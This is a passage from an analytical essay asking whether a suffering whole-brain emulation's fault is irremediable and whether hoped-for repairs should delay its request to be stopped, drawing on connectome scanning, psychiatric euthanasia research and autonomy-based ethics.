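The story comes from an advocate of brain preservation, and nobody has tried the procedure. The instance could judge a setting only against its memory, which the fault might also have affected. It might also be satisfied with a setting that differed from the source brain's in ways it never noticed, though this would matter little to an instance that mainly wants the pain to stop.

### Molecules the scan never recorded

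Electron microscopes record little of the brain's chemistry, so an emulation could have the right wiring and still lack data on how many opioid receptors a pathway has, or on the ion channels that set how easily a neuron fires. The fly map also lacks electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells. Dorkenwald and colleagues left them out because finding them will take a new, higher-resolution dataset, so more proofreading of the existing images won't reveal them.

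If the brain tissue survives, scanning it again might recover details that the first scan missed. Hayworth expects glutaraldehyde, the usual fixative, to hold most proteins in place, and a brain stored at −130°C should then hardly decay. Researchers using a method called LICONN have already labelled a protein that marks electrical connections between cells. They expanded the tissue in a swelling gel so that an ordinary light microscope could resolve synapses. Labelling the ion channels in a whole human brain would be much harder. Hayworth imagines stains that would make each type of channel visible to an electron microscope, but he admits that this is speculative and that existing protein labels often work less well in tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde.

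A successful re-scan would give the company a new emulation, but that alone would not help the instance already in pain. The engineers could also use the new data to patch that instance. If they could tell from the tissue how many receptors the pathway had, they could enter that number in the running instance without changing its memories.

If an ion beam has milled the tissue away and the images contain no indirect trace of the missing detail, it can only be filled in with an estimate. Hayworth explains that in the most detailed models, modellers already identify a neuron's type and give it ion channel densities estimated from experiments on other neurons of that type. He thinks small errors in these estimates would largely cancel out across a network. A possible exception, he notes, is Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, where some learned information may depend on the cell's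 own ion channels instead of its synapses. Giving these cells typical values would erase anything a person had learned in that way.

Filling gaps with typical values is riskiest where brains differ most. The strong connections in the whole-brain fly map largely agreed with those in the half-brain map, which came from a different fly. But Dorkenwald and colleagues note high variability in the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, so typical values are unlikely to restore a lost memory.

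Pain control may be a better candidate for repair. If engineers gave average pain control to someone who had always been unusually tough about toothache, that person would lose the trait but would no longer be in agony.

### Tissue lost in preparation

Some of the brain may never reach the microscope in a usable state. Technicians can tear or lose a section, and a blocked blood vessel can keep the fixative out of a whole area, which then decays. Hayworth proposes that an independent organisation take needle samples from any suspect region before long-term storage. This could reveal the damage but would not undo it. The engineers cannot re-scan the missing part, because they have neither images of it nor tissue from it.

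A small gap may do little harm. Sections are often 30 to 100 nanometres thick and a synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, so losing one section usually removes only part of a synapse. Proofreaders can try to match the cut fibres on either side of the gap, but this is slow, and missing sections are a main reason people have to correct maps by hand.

Barcoding gives each neuron its own combination of marker molecules, which would make it easier to recognise two fragments of the same cell across a wide gap. The genes for the markers have to get into the neurons while the person is alive, so barcoding can't help with a brain that has already been cut up. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one virus that can carry such genes in from the bloodstream, but it reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

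If the gap were larger, the engineers would have to invent what was missing. They could build a typical replacement for tissue that had mainly damped pain, and this might well end the suffering. But if the tissue had held memories of the person's childhood, a typical replacement would leave the emulation with either no childhood memories or false ones.

### Information-theoretic death

Software errors, most tracing errors and some badly fitted parameters are faults in how good data was modelled. Future engineers could repair them faithfully, so that the emulation worked as its source brain did. Even with better tools, they could not do this for a setting that left no trace in the images, the tissue or anything else, because they would have no evidence of what it was.

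The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly separates scanning, which means reading out the state of one particular brain, from the rest of the work, which it calls functionalization. The difference matters for repair because a better understanding of how neurons work could improve every emulation whose data the makers kept, while a better scanner is useful only for brains that still exist.

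In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and supporter of cryonics (storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), uses the title phrase for irreversible loss. By his definition, a person is dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. His example is someone who has a heart attack and is cremated. He contrasts this with a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the data are still on its disk, so somebody could restore it completely with enough effort.

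Merkle is very optimistic about repair in general. In *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, he expects future tools to rearrange the molecules of frozen tissue almost at will, like Lego bricks, but says even these "will not let us cure all injuries". The molecules may all still be there, but repair also requires knowing where they belonged. He acknowledges that this limit depends on current physics, and that certain kinds of time travel, for instance, would remove it.

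A fault could be irremediable in the strictest sense if the information needed to repair it no longer existed. If a company had milled a brain away and erased every image and copy of the data, an expert could be about as certain as anyone ever is that nobody will recover the brain's wiring. By contrast, doctors can't honestly certify that nobody will ever cure a disease.

Few cases would be so clear. To show that one pain setting is permanently lost, an expert would have to rule out indirect traces in the images, in any leftover tissue, in recordings from the person's life and in the instance itself. The protein predictions from LICONN are a reason not to rule these out too quickly. There is also no sharp line between recovering a value and filling it in. Images of the person's own brain might narrow the setting to a small range, and the engineers would then choose a typical value within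 that range.

Merkle's definition is about losing a whole person, and an instance that remembers its life and argues for its own request is not lost in that sense. If only its pain setting is missing, most of the record is intact. *Defining Death*, a web page on brain preservation, offers a variant in which death is the irreversible loss of the information in the brain that the person values. Few people would value their exact sensitivity to pain as much as their memories, so most would probably accept an average setting if it ended the agony.

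The strict sense is therefore a poor test of whether suffering is irremediable. A fill-in may end the pain within a week even though the original setting is gone for good. An instance may also suffer for decades with every image safe on a disk, because nobody can interpret the images, and it is much harder to judge how soon anybody will. Lost information makes the suffering itself irremediable only if a fill-in can't relieve it, or if the gap is so large that filling it would replace most of the person.

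The options for repairing the instance in pain depend largely on what the company kept. If it has the images and they show the strength of the pathway, a faithful patch is possible in principle. If it deleted the images and milled the tissue away, the original setting probably can't be recovered, and waiting another twenty years is unlikely to change that. The engineers could still try a fill-in, which requires no further information about this particular brain. An outside assessor could find out today what the company kept, without predicting the progress of neuroscience.

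## How well future repairs can be predicted

An outside assessor can find out what the company kept, but can only forecast whether and when its engineers will turn that into a working repair. Someone who says "This will be repaired" is claiming both that a repair is possible and that it will come soon enough to help. Doctors have to assess both claims when a patient asks to die, and researchers have studied how well they do it.

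### Doctors' forecasts of recovery

Nicolini, Jardas and colleagues (2023), in *Irremediability in psychiatric euthanasia*, asked whether psychiatrists can tell which patients will never recover. They chose treatment-resistant depression, which writers on euthanasia often use as the standard example of an irremediable mental illness. They searched PubMed for evidence on how the condition is defined, how patients fare over several years, and whether anyone can predict a single patient's outcome.

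The term has no settled meaning. One review counted 155 definitions in 150 studies, and about half required at least two failed treatments. *Addressing 'futility' in psychiatry*, a consensus statement from 2026, points out that many other treatments remain after two failures, but psychiatrists know very little about which to recommend next or in what order.

Four studies followed patients whom doctors had already classed as treatment-resistant. The patients had typically been ill for 16 to 22 years, yet about three years later between 60 and 69 percent were well or much better. The studies were small, with 71 to 118 patients each. The same research group ran all four, and two of them used the same patients. Some patients had received intensive hospital treatment that many patients never get. Still, long illness and repeated failed treatments didn't rule out recovery.

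Nicolini and colleagues then examined 22 studies that tried to predict outcomes for individuals. Thirteen concerned patients for whom treatment had already failed, but all but two had fewer than fifty participants, and most tried to predict only whether a patient would respond to one treatment. Only one model used data from ordinary care and predicted outcomes as far as two years ahead. It covered 804 Dutch patients and identified 47 percent of those who would still be depressed at the end of the two years.

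Nicolini and colleagues call this chance level, which doesn't follow from the 47 percent alone. A coin toss would also catch about half of the lasting cases, but it would wrongly flag half of the other patients, and the figure doesn't show how many of those the model flagged. Still, the model missed about half of the lasting cases and nobody had tested it on a new group of patients, so it would be a poor basis for telling someone that she will never get better.

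They conclude that clinicians cannot meet an objective standard of irremediability for this illness. They leave open how reliable a forecast the law should require, and how much their conclusion matters depends on that. Their evidence also weakens forecasts that a particular patient will recover. A psychiatrist can tell a patient that most people in these studies improved within a few years, but not that she will be one of them. A company that tells an instance it will be repaired is also making a claim about one individual, but without group figures to base it on.

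Dutch psychiatrists who judge whether a patient's suffering is irremediable know how weak their forecasts are. For *Establishing irremediable psychiatric suffering in the context of medical assistance in dying* (2022), van Veen, Ruissen and colleagues interviewed eleven of them in early 2019, for about an hour each. Ten had assessed requests for assistance in dying as independent experts, and two had helped a patient to die. The researchers chose both supporters and opponents of the practice.

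The psychiatrists saw irremediability as a claim about the future, but most of them defined it by past treatment. They checked whether the patient had received the treatments in the guidelines, whether those treatments had been any good, and whether anything was left to try. One, who admitted to exaggerating, said that ten psychiatrists would write "10 completely different letters" about the same patient. Another had seen people recover years after their doctors had more or less given up on them.

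Some of the eleven argued that there is always another psychiatric treatment to try, so nobody can establish that a patient's suffering is irremediable. Others thought it was unreasonable to answer a request to die with endless further attempts at treatment. Engineers repairing an emulation could easily have the same disagreement, since there is always another setting to try.

The instance also has a history of failed treatment, because the engineers have tried every way they know to switch off its pain. But a standard treatment that fails in one patient has usually worked in others, so its failure is evidence about that patient. The engineers' methods have no record of success, so their failure may only show that the methods were bad, which makes it weaker evidence that nothing will work.

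In *Irremediable Psychiatric Suffering in The Context of Medical Assistance in Dying*, Van Veen, Evans and colleagues (2022) questioned Dutch and Belgian experts in two rounds to find criteria they could agree on for judging psychiatric suffering irremediable. In *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, Tripi, Giantesani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 articles and still listed the lack of standard criteria among the field's persistent problems. They describe treatment resistance as a matter of probability, which does not establish that an illness is irreversible.

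Doctors' written reports can sound much more certain. *Assisted death in eating disorders* (Roff and Cook-Cottone, 2024) reviewed journals and government reports and found at least 60 people with eating disorders who had an assisted death between 2012 and 2024. Only 19 of them, 17 Dutch and two American, had a case summary detailed enough to show the doctors' reasons. In 95 percent of those 19 cases, the reports described the disorder as irremediable, incurable or untreatable, usually because the patient had been ill for a long time and treatment had brought no lasting results.

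Roff and Cook-Cottone found these reasons poorly supported. Some studies have linked a longer illness to a worse outcome, but a recent meta-analysis found no significant relationship between length of illness and response to treatment. Another study followed 121 patients with anorexia and found that about a third had recovered after nine years and two-thirds after 22. Half of those still ill at nine years had recovered by year 22.

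The 19 cases are not a representative sample. The Dutch committees publish a small selection to illustrate how they apply the law, so the summaries use the law's terms. Both reviewers disclose that they have recovered from eating disorders, and one runs a charity that helps others to recover. Nobody can check the doctors' forecasts, because the patients are dead. The review gives good grounds for doubting the doctors' reasoning, but it can't show that any of the 19 would have recovered.

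That last problem affects every granted request, because the patient's death removes the only evidence that could prove the forecast wrong. With emulations, a company could keep a description of the fault, and its engineers could check years later whether that kind of fault had become repairable, even if they had stopped the instance.

Doctors are more confident about physical illness. Jenniskens and Mevenkamp (2025), in *Willingness of Dutch general practitioners to grant euthanasia and assisted suicide requests*, surveyed 103 family doctors. About 95 percent were willing to help a patient with a physical condition to die, but only 46 percent would do so for a mental one, and the researchers think clinical uncertainty may be part of the reason. A psychiatrist interviewed by van Veen and colleagues said that "with cancer you just know". Like a tumour, the fault in the instance has a location.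 But doctors know how tumours behave because they have seen thousands of them, and the engineers may never have seen this fault before.

### From a known defect to a treatment

Knowing where an emulation's fault lies should help somewhat in predicting whether it can be repaired. That help may be limited, because genetics researchers found the exact defect behind several diseases long before anyone could treat them.

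In 1989, researchers in Toronto and Michigan identified the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which thick mucus clogs the lungs. Many people expected gene therapy to follow quickly. Doctors gave it to the first patients in 1993, but it never became a working treatment. The first drug to act on the faulty protein, ivacaftor, won approval in the United States in January 2012, 23 years after the discovery, and suited only about 4 percent of patients. A three-drug combination that suits around 90 percent followed in October 2019. Most of the remaining patients have mutations that these drugs don't help.

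The prospects for treating Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys parts of the brain, once looked at least as promising. Researchers traced the disease to a region of chromosome 4 in 1983 and found the gene in 1993, and all patients have the same kind of mutation. Drugs can reduce the involuntary movements, but slowing the disease has proved much harder. In March 2021 Roche stopped dosing patients in a large trial of tominersen, a drug that lowers levels of the harmful protein. Patients on the more frequent dose had done worse than those on placebo.

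In September 2025, 32 years after researchers discovered the gene that causes Huntington's disease, the company uniQure reported that a gene therapy had slowed the disease by 75 percent over three years. The company had followed only twelve patients on the high dose for that long, and it compared them with untreated patients from outside the trial. By the end of 2025 no regulator had approved the therapy.

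In 1993 a doctor could truthfully have told patients with either disease that researchers knew the cause and were working on a treatment. The patients still could not have known from this whether to expect one in nineteen years or in more than thirty.

Some of these delays would not affect an emulation. A drug has to reach the right cells, do little harm elsewhere and get through years of trials, whereas an engineer can change one pathway and leave the rest of the model alone. The engineers still have to find out what to change and by how much. The repair might take an afternoon once they know that, but if they know only which pathway is at fault, they are closer to the geneticists of 1989, who knew where to look but still had decades of work ahead.

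### AIDS patients in Amsterdam

AIDS is an example of a disease for which treatment arrived soon after some patients had chosen to die. *Cases of euthanasia and assisted suicide reported to the public prosecutor* covers North Holland, the province that includes Amsterdam, from 1984 to 1993. Doctors there reported 1,707 cases, and about 150 of the patients (9 percent) had AIDS.

*Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in homosexual men with AIDS* (Bindels, Krol and colleagues, *Lancet*, February 1996) studied 131 Amsterdam men. All had received an AIDS diagnosis between 1985 and 1992 and died before 1 January 1995. Twenty-nine of them, or 22 percent, died by euthanasia or assisted suicide. Men who survived longer after diagnosis were more likely to die this way.

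Combination therapy, which uses several drugs together to suppress HIV, reached Dutch patients in the same year as the article. *Changes in First-Line cART Regimens and Short-Term Clinical Outcome* (Smit, Smit and colleagues, 2013) traces its use in a Dutch cohort of 10,278 people from 1996 to 2010. *Cause-Specific Mortality in HIV-Positive Patients Who Survived Ten Years* follows 13,011 European and North American patients who started the therapy between 1996 and 1999 and were still alive a decade later. Five percent of them died during further follow-up, which averaged roughly four years. These figures exclude everyone who died in the first ten years, but they show that many people with HIV now had decades to live.

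The Amsterdam men's doctors judged that most of them would have died naturally within a month without euthanasia. Bindels and colleagues also compared these men's immune cells with those of men who had died naturally, and found no sign that euthanasia had substantially shortened the lives of those who chose it. A man who died by euthanasia in December 1994 died less than two years before the new drugs arrived, but he would very probably not have lived to receive them even if he had waited.

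The study includes only men who had died before 1995, so it would miss anyone who asked for euthanasia, put it off and lived to receive the new drugs. The word "most" also allows that a few might have lived longer than a month, but they would have had to live much longer than that to reach 1996.

Hindsight also makes effective AIDS treatment look more predictable than it was. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no approved vaccine, and effective drug treatment came twelve years after her announcement. In 1994, only two years before that treatment arrived, a large British and French trial called Concorde reported the discouraging result that patients who started the main AIDS drug of the time early lived no longer than those who started it late.

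People also remember AIDS because the treatment came. A patient who had held on since 1993 hoping for a treatment for Huntington's disease would have waited in vain for more than thirty years, but people don't cite that case as a warning against waiting. A fair record would include both diseases and the many others that researchers expected to cure and didn't.

Unlike the Amsterdam men's illness, a fault in an emulation need not be fatal. An instance that looked beyond help in December 1994 could have kept running until 1996 and been repaired after two years of pain. It could also have still been waiting for a repair three decades later, and nobody in 1994 could have known which would happen.

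### Ten years to a human brain

A repair may depend on neuroscience that nobody has done yet, and people who build brain models have sometimes been far too optimistic about how soon that work would be done. In July 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, told a TED conference that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union later backed the Human Brain Project, which grew out of his plans. It began in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a proposed budget of about a billion euros.

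Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's direction and management, and Markram soon lost his leading role. In 2015 his Lausanne team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases and computing tools but no simulated human brain.

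Markram knew as much about simulating neurons as almost anyone. He was also raising money for the work, and a ten-year forecast attracts funding more easily than a fifty-year one.

Anders Sandberg made a more careful prediction in 2014, when he published a Monte Carlo model of how emulation might develop. The model repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as how much biological detail an emulation needs and how fast computing power grows, and each time calculates the year in which human emulation becomes possible. The results spread over much of this century. Nobody can say yet whether he was right, though the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades is compatible with his results. Such a wide range may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it is of little use to someone who has to decide whether to wait.

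If the engineers have no better evidence, they can base a prediction on how long they have been searching for a repair. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last when there is no reason to think the present is near its beginning or end. If a search has gone on for *t* years without success, the rule gives a chance of *s*/(*t* + *s*) that it will end within the next *s* years.

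After two years of failed attempts on the instance's pain, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of a repair within two more years, and about 83 percent within ten. After ten years of failure, the chance of a repair within the next two falls to 17 percent. This baseline is crude because it leaves out everything the engineers know about the fault and assumes they will eventually succeed. But it reflects the sound part of relying on treatment history, that a long run of failures makes a quick success less likely. If the company still expects a repair next spring, it should be able to explain what has changed.

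### Trying a repair on copies

Once engineers have a repair to try, they can predict whether it will work much better than a doctor could. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* lists several reasons why psychiatrists find prognosis difficult. They know little about the causes of mental illness, have hardly any reliable biological markers, often disagree about diagnoses, and can't easily predict what a treatment will do. Engineers could read the activity of any neuron in an emulation at any time, which should help with causes and diagnosis. They could also try a treatment on a copy to see what it does.

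To test a patch, researchers would pause the instance, start two copies from its snapshot and patch only one. If the patched copy reports that the pain has gone and the other is still in agony, the patch almost certainly made the difference, because the two were identical until then. Clinical trials need large groups partly because patients differ from one another.

If the hardware could run a copy at a thousand times normal speed, the engineers could observe three subjective years, roughly the length of the studies of depressed patients, in about 26 hours. The first emulations would probably run far more slowly, so the engineers might learn little from early tests about whether a repair lasts.

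If the software always produces the same result from the same state and inputs, a hundred identical copies in identical surroundings will all react to a repair in the same way, so repeating the test on more copies would add little. The engineers would have to vary what the copies experience to learn whether the repair keeps working in ordinary life.

To find out whether a repair also works in other people, researchers would need emulations of other people with the same fault. If the repair succeeded in all *n* independent cases, they could be about 95 percent confident, by a statistical rule of thumb, that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Even after thirty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly one in ten.

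Whether thirty such emulations exist depends on what caused the fault. If modellers had used the same poor rule to set the pain pathways in every emulation, one successful repair would be evidence that the others could be repaired too. But there might never be a second case if the fault arose because a technician tore one section of one brain.

Every unrepaired copy made for these tests is another instance in pain. The tests can show whether a particular repair works, but not when the engineers will come up with one, although trying many ideas at once should shorten the search. The engineers in the hypothetical case have no untested repair left to try, so for now copies would help them look for one but wouldn't let them tell the instance when it will be repaired.

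### When the maker gives the prognosis

Dutch doctors must get an independent opinion before they grant a request to die. In the hypothetical case, the same company diagnoses the fault, develops the treatment, decides how much to spend on it, forecasts when it will be ready and decides whether the instance keeps running.

The company has several incentives to be optimistic about a repair. A human emulation would have cost a great deal to make, and stopping it for good would be a public admission of failure. The engineers may also be learning from the instance while it runs. These incentives could bias the forecast even if everyone is honest, because people who have spent years on a project often believe in it a little more than the evidence justifies.

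A company's estimate could also be biased towards pessimism. Running an emulation costs money, and one that complains of agony is embarrassing, so a company short of funds might find it convenient to declare the fault beyond repair. Doctors can be too pessimistic even without such a motive. Roff and Cook-Cottone cite research in which physicians tended towards pessimism about seriously ill patients, and their personalities and attitudes affected their forecasts. So an assessor can't assume that a repair will come later than the company estimates.

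Vague forecasts make these biases hard to detect. If the company says that a repair might come next spring, nothing that happens next spring can prove it wrong. It should instead have to give the probability of a repair by a particular date and say which results it expects along the way. An assessor could then compare its forecasts with what happened. Suppose the company had given each of twenty different faults a 70 percent chance of repair within a year, and had repaired five of them in that time. If its forecasts had been accurate, it would have repaired about fourteen, so the assessor would have good reason to distrust its next forecast of 70 percent.

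The makers of the first human emulations would have no record of predicting repairs to them. But they would probably have worked on animal emulations first, so an assessor could ask how often they had predicted a repair in an emulated mouse and how long the repair had then taken. Animals can't describe their pain, so this record would be most useful for faults that show up in behaviour or in the model's activity.

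The assessor would also need to see the failed attempts and the staffing plans, because a promise to finish a repair by next spring deserves little trust if two engineers are working on it part-time. Engineers from a rival company might judge the technical side, but they would have interests of their own. The assessor could ask two outside teams for separate forecasts before either sees the company's. If the teams' forecasts differed as widely as the psychiatrists' ten letters, the assessor would at least know how little anyone could predict.

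The instance can talk only to people the company connects it with, so it may never hear a second opinion unless someone requires the company to allow one.

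## Whether a possible cure defeats a present request

Suppose the company does allow a second opinion, and the outside engineers think somebody will probably repair the fault one day, though they can't say when. The instance listens to them and still asks the company to stop running it. The company must decide how much a cure that doesn't exist yet should count against the request. Psychiatrists and philosophers have debated much the same question for decades, mostly about patients with severe mental illness.

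### The argument from future cures

The case for making the instance wait goes roughly like this:

1. If the company stops the instance for good, nobody can undo it.
2. If the company keeps it running, a repair may come.
3. A repaired instance could have a long life that it would be glad of.
4. The company can always grant the request later, but it can't take back a stop.
5. So the request should wait for as long as a repair remains possible.

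Most of the argument's force comes from the fourth step. Somebody who is unsure has a reason to wait until they know more, because waiting leaves both options open and stopping does not.

The argument is weak for someone dying of cancer, because a new cure is unlikely to arrive in the weeks they have left. It is much stronger for illnesses that aren't fatal. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* points out that many psychiatric patients have decades in which they might recover spontaneously or researchers might develop new treatments. An emulation on well-maintained hardware could have even longer.

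The same article describes an early defender of caution, the Dutch psychiatrist F. van Ree. In 1982 he wrote about three patients who persistently wanted to die. Two killed themselves, and the third recovered after long involuntary treatment in a clinic. Van Ree concluded that assisted death should be a last resort. A year later he wrote that nobody could judge such a request soundly without having seen people recover from a seemingly hopeless depression.

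*Treatment-resistant depression and physician-assisted death* concludes that the law should not offer a patient an assisted death if nobody knows whether further treatment could restore the patient's will to live. The argument rests partly on this uncertainty and partly on doctors' professional integrity. Engineers have no comparable professional tradition, but the point about uncertainty still applies to them.

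Other opponents worry that agreeing to such a request takes away hope. A depressed patient's recovery depends partly on expecting to recover, so a psychiatrist who agrees that nothing more will help may make recovery less likely. This argument applies less well to the instance, because its pain comes from a pathway with the wrong strength and won't fade if the instance becomes more hopeful. But the engineers' expectations could still matter, because they may not look very hard for a repair if they expect the company to stop the instance next month.

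The evidence for waiting is weaker than it first appears. Van Ree's third patient recovered with treatment that already existed. As far as anyone can tell, most of the depressed patients in the follow-up studies that Nicolini and colleagues reviewed did too, unless they got better with time. Those recoveries are a good reason to try every available treatment before giving up, but a much weaker reason to wait for somebody to invent one, which is what the company is asking the instance to do.

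The fourth step also makes waiting look easier to reverse than it is. The company can still grant the request after a year, but it can't undo that year's suffering, even with a rollback that erases every memory of it. A defender of waiting can reply that a year is a limited loss, whereas stopping the instance might deprive it of centuries of good life. That reply is fair if the wait will last a year, but the company hasn't promised that, and a wait with no end date isn't a limited loss.

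### No cure and no known cure

No doctor can certify that a cure will never come, so the argument, applied strictly, would rule out every patient. An opponent of all assisted death might welcome that result, but a working euthanasia law can't require such certainty. *No (true) right to die* (van den Ende and Asscher, 2024) reports that Dutch doctors helped 8,720 patients to die in 2022.

"Incurable" can mean that people know no cure exists, or only that they don't know of one. Doctors can usually establish only the second. Dutch and Belgian clinicians must judge irremediability "according to current medical understanding", according to the abstract of a paper by Nicolini and colleagues that an MP read aloud in a committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca. That standard fits the second meaning much better.

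In *Treatment-resistant major depressive disorder and assisted dying* (2015), Schuklenk and van de Vathorst argued that competent patients with treatment-resistant depression should be treated like patients with other chronic conditions that have made life permanently not worth living to them. In a blog post about the paper, *We should not Prevent Some Depressed People from Access to Assisted Dying*, Schuklenk (2015) writes that there is no relief for these patients because their illness has proved untreatable, often over decades. The inference works if "no relief" means that nothing reasonable is available now, but not if it means that nothing ever will be, since decades of failure can't rule out a discovery next year. A critic could fairly challenge both philosophers' use of the word "permanently", which sounds like a prediction.

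Most Dutch psychiatrists don't seem to think they have to consider possible future treatments when deciding on a euthanasia request. In the survey reported in *Public and physicians' support for euthanasia in people suffering from psychiatric disorders*, 22 percent said a psychiatrist must consider whether an effective treatment might become available. Some of the others may have been unsure. But Van den Ende and Asscher report that psychiatrists do consider alternatives in the foreseeable future as well as present ones, perhaps because their patients tend to have longer to live.

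A judgment about the present can still be demanding, since psychiatrists base it largely on the treatments a patient has already had. According to *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*, 53 Dutch and Belgian psychiatrists agreed that the complaints should have lasted at least a few years, if only to allow time for the recommended treatments, and that the number of treatments a patient has to undergo should be limited. *Assessing and managing patients with borderline personality disorder* (Links, Aslam and Brodeur, 2024) endorses postponing the judgment when a patient hasn't been ill long enough to have had much treatment.

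A company could apply the same reasoning to an instance that had run for a week, if its engineers had tried only two of the ten methods they knew. But psychiatric patients need years partly because each treatment takes months to work. Engineers might try all ten methods in a few days, and they would then have no such reason to make the instance wait for years.

### The sufferer's own judgment

A patient can agree that a cure may come and still not want to wait for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*, Robert Young argues that a competent, critically ill person's own view of whether continued life benefits her should carry the greatest weight. He points out that it already does when she refuses life-sustaining treatment. But he thinks assisted death must be justified by both respect for her choice and a benefit to her well-being.

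Davis and Mathison, in *The Case for an Autonomy-Centered View of Physician-Assisted Death*, call this the Joint View and reject it, holding that autonomy alone is enough. They argue that a separate test of well-being is either unnecessary, given a plausible account of autonomous choice, or much too restrictive, since people have many other reasons for wanting to die.

A future cure matters in very different ways under the two positions, as Braun's (2022) *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide* helps to show. If assisted death has to benefit the person, an assessor needs an account of when death is a benefit. On a popular account, death is bad for someone if it deprives her of a future with more well-being than suffering, and good for her if it spares her a future with more suffering than well-being. The assessor then has to predict her future, and a likely cure could reverse the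 conclusion about whether death would benefit her.

If autonomy is enough to justify helping someone die, nobody has to predict whether a cure will be found. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to a self-determined death that doesn't depend on being ill. Braun explains that this approach allows people to get help with suicide even if their condition could be improved. Since even an existing treatment is no reason to refuse a request under this approach, the possibility of a treatment in twenty years isn't one either.

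The German ruling covers only assisted suicide, so the person has to carry out the last act herself. Braun thinks that almost anyone who can communicate a request could do this with the right equipment, such as an infusion controlled by eye movements. Engineers could easily give an instance a stop button. But the ruling also leaves everyone free to refuse to help, and since the instance can ask only the company, the company's refusal would amount to a veto.

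Suppose the instance has wanted to stop for a year, and this evening the engineers tell it that they will install a tested repair tomorrow morning. On the autonomy-only view, if the instance understands this and still insists, the company may stop it tonight. Many people would think the company should wait until morning. If they are right, some future cures do justify delaying a request to stop, and the dispute is over which ones.

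A less drastic option is to tell the sufferer about the possible cure and let them decide. Stergiopoulos, Bastidas-Bilbao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 adults with mental illness and 25 family members in Ontario for *Care considerations in medical assistance in dying for persons with mental illness*. One patient wanted doctors to tell applicants that someone might develop a treatment later and that they would miss it if they died. The instance has already been told this and hasn't changed its mind.

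### Young's life-expectancy condition

Young also lists five conditions that advocates of voluntary euthanasia often propose. One is that the person must be unlikely to benefit from the discovery of a cure "during what remains of her life expectancy". He reasons that medical breakthroughs usually take a long time, so doctors can normally say when somebody's condition is incurable.

This condition works well for the patients he has in mind, because another of the five requires a terminal illness. A cure that takes ten years to find is no use to someone with so little time left. An emulation has no natural lifespan, so the same condition gives a very different result.

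If the chance of finding a repair in any given year is a fixed *p*, the chance of finding one within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, someone with six months to live has about a 0.5 percent chance of living to see the repair, and someone with forty years left has about a 33 percent chance. For an emulation that could run for 500 years, the chance is over 99 percent, although the average wait would be about a century. If *p* is 0.1 percent, it takes 5,000 years to reach the same figure. So an emulation that could run indefinitely would be "likely to benefit" from almost any repair, however slow the research, and could never meet Young's condition.

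That result depends on the yearly chance of a cure staying roughly constant. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, perhaps because the engineers who understood the fault kept leaving, the total chance of a cure would never exceed 2 percent, however long the instance ran. An assessor would have to know which pattern was closer to the truth, and nobody can forecast a research programme over centuries.

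An emulation's life expectancy also depends partly on its makers. If the company expected to go bankrupt and switch off its computers within months, the instance would probably meet Young's condition. If a foundation then offered to pay for the hardware indefinitely, the instance would no longer meet the condition, although neither its pain nor the state of the research had changed.

The years a psychiatric patient has left are a reason to doubt that the suffering is irremediable, but they also mean the suffering is likely to last much longer, which can make the need for assisted death more pressing. Van den Ende and Asscher call this the lifespan paradox. Schuklenk argues similarly that treatment-resistant depression is in some sense worse than end-stage cancer, because the cancer patient will die soon even if doctors refuse the request. An instance in pain could run for centuries, which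 would leave more time to find a repair but could also prolong its agony.

Doctors sometimes approve requests for assisted death from patients who could otherwise live for many years. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* (2024) describes Zoraya and Aurelia, two young women who were in good physical health and had no terminal diagnosis when doctors approved their requests.

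One could save Young's condition by replacing life expectancy with the longest wait it is reasonable to ask of the person. For terminal patients, life expectancy was already a proxy for this wait. This would bring the condition close to Dutch practice, where an alternative to euthanasia must bring significant relief within a reasonable period and at an acceptable burden.

### Three strengths of prospect

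Those Dutch requirements give different answers depending on how far the engineers have got.

| Prospect of repair | Significant relief | Reasonable period | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Does it defeat the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merely conceivable | Unknown, as there is no method to assess | No date | Impossible to judge | No |
| Under active research | Plausible but unproven | Only with good evidence for a near date | Depends on the wait and the kind of repair | Usually not, though it can justify a short delay |
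| Shown to work on another emulation, with a date set | Likely, if the fault is the same | Yes, if the date is near in subjective time | Usually, if the instance keeps its memories | Usually, until the date |

A repair is merely conceivable if the engineers have no particular treatment in mind and can say only that neuroscience will improve and somebody may then know what to do. An assessor then has no treatment to judge. A repair may still come, but the same was true for nearly every patient who has ever received euthanasia. A company that refused the request on this ground would have to explain why the instance should meet a standard that almost no human patient could.

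Estimates for when the instance in pain could be repaired range from next spring to twenty years from now. The company therefore can't show that a repair will come within a reasonable period, and the research alone doesn't defeat the instance's request. The answer would be different if the company could ask the instance to wait for as long as a repair remained possible, but a Dutch doctor, who has to find relief within a reasonable time, can't accept that premise.

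Active research can still justify a short delay. Suppose the engineers have found a candidate setting and will know in ten days whether it works. The company could reasonably ask the instance to wait for the result, at least if the instance isn't running much faster than normal. Waiting for a result that is definitely coming is less to ask than waiting for a cure. If the test fails, the instance has a somewhat stronger case for its request.

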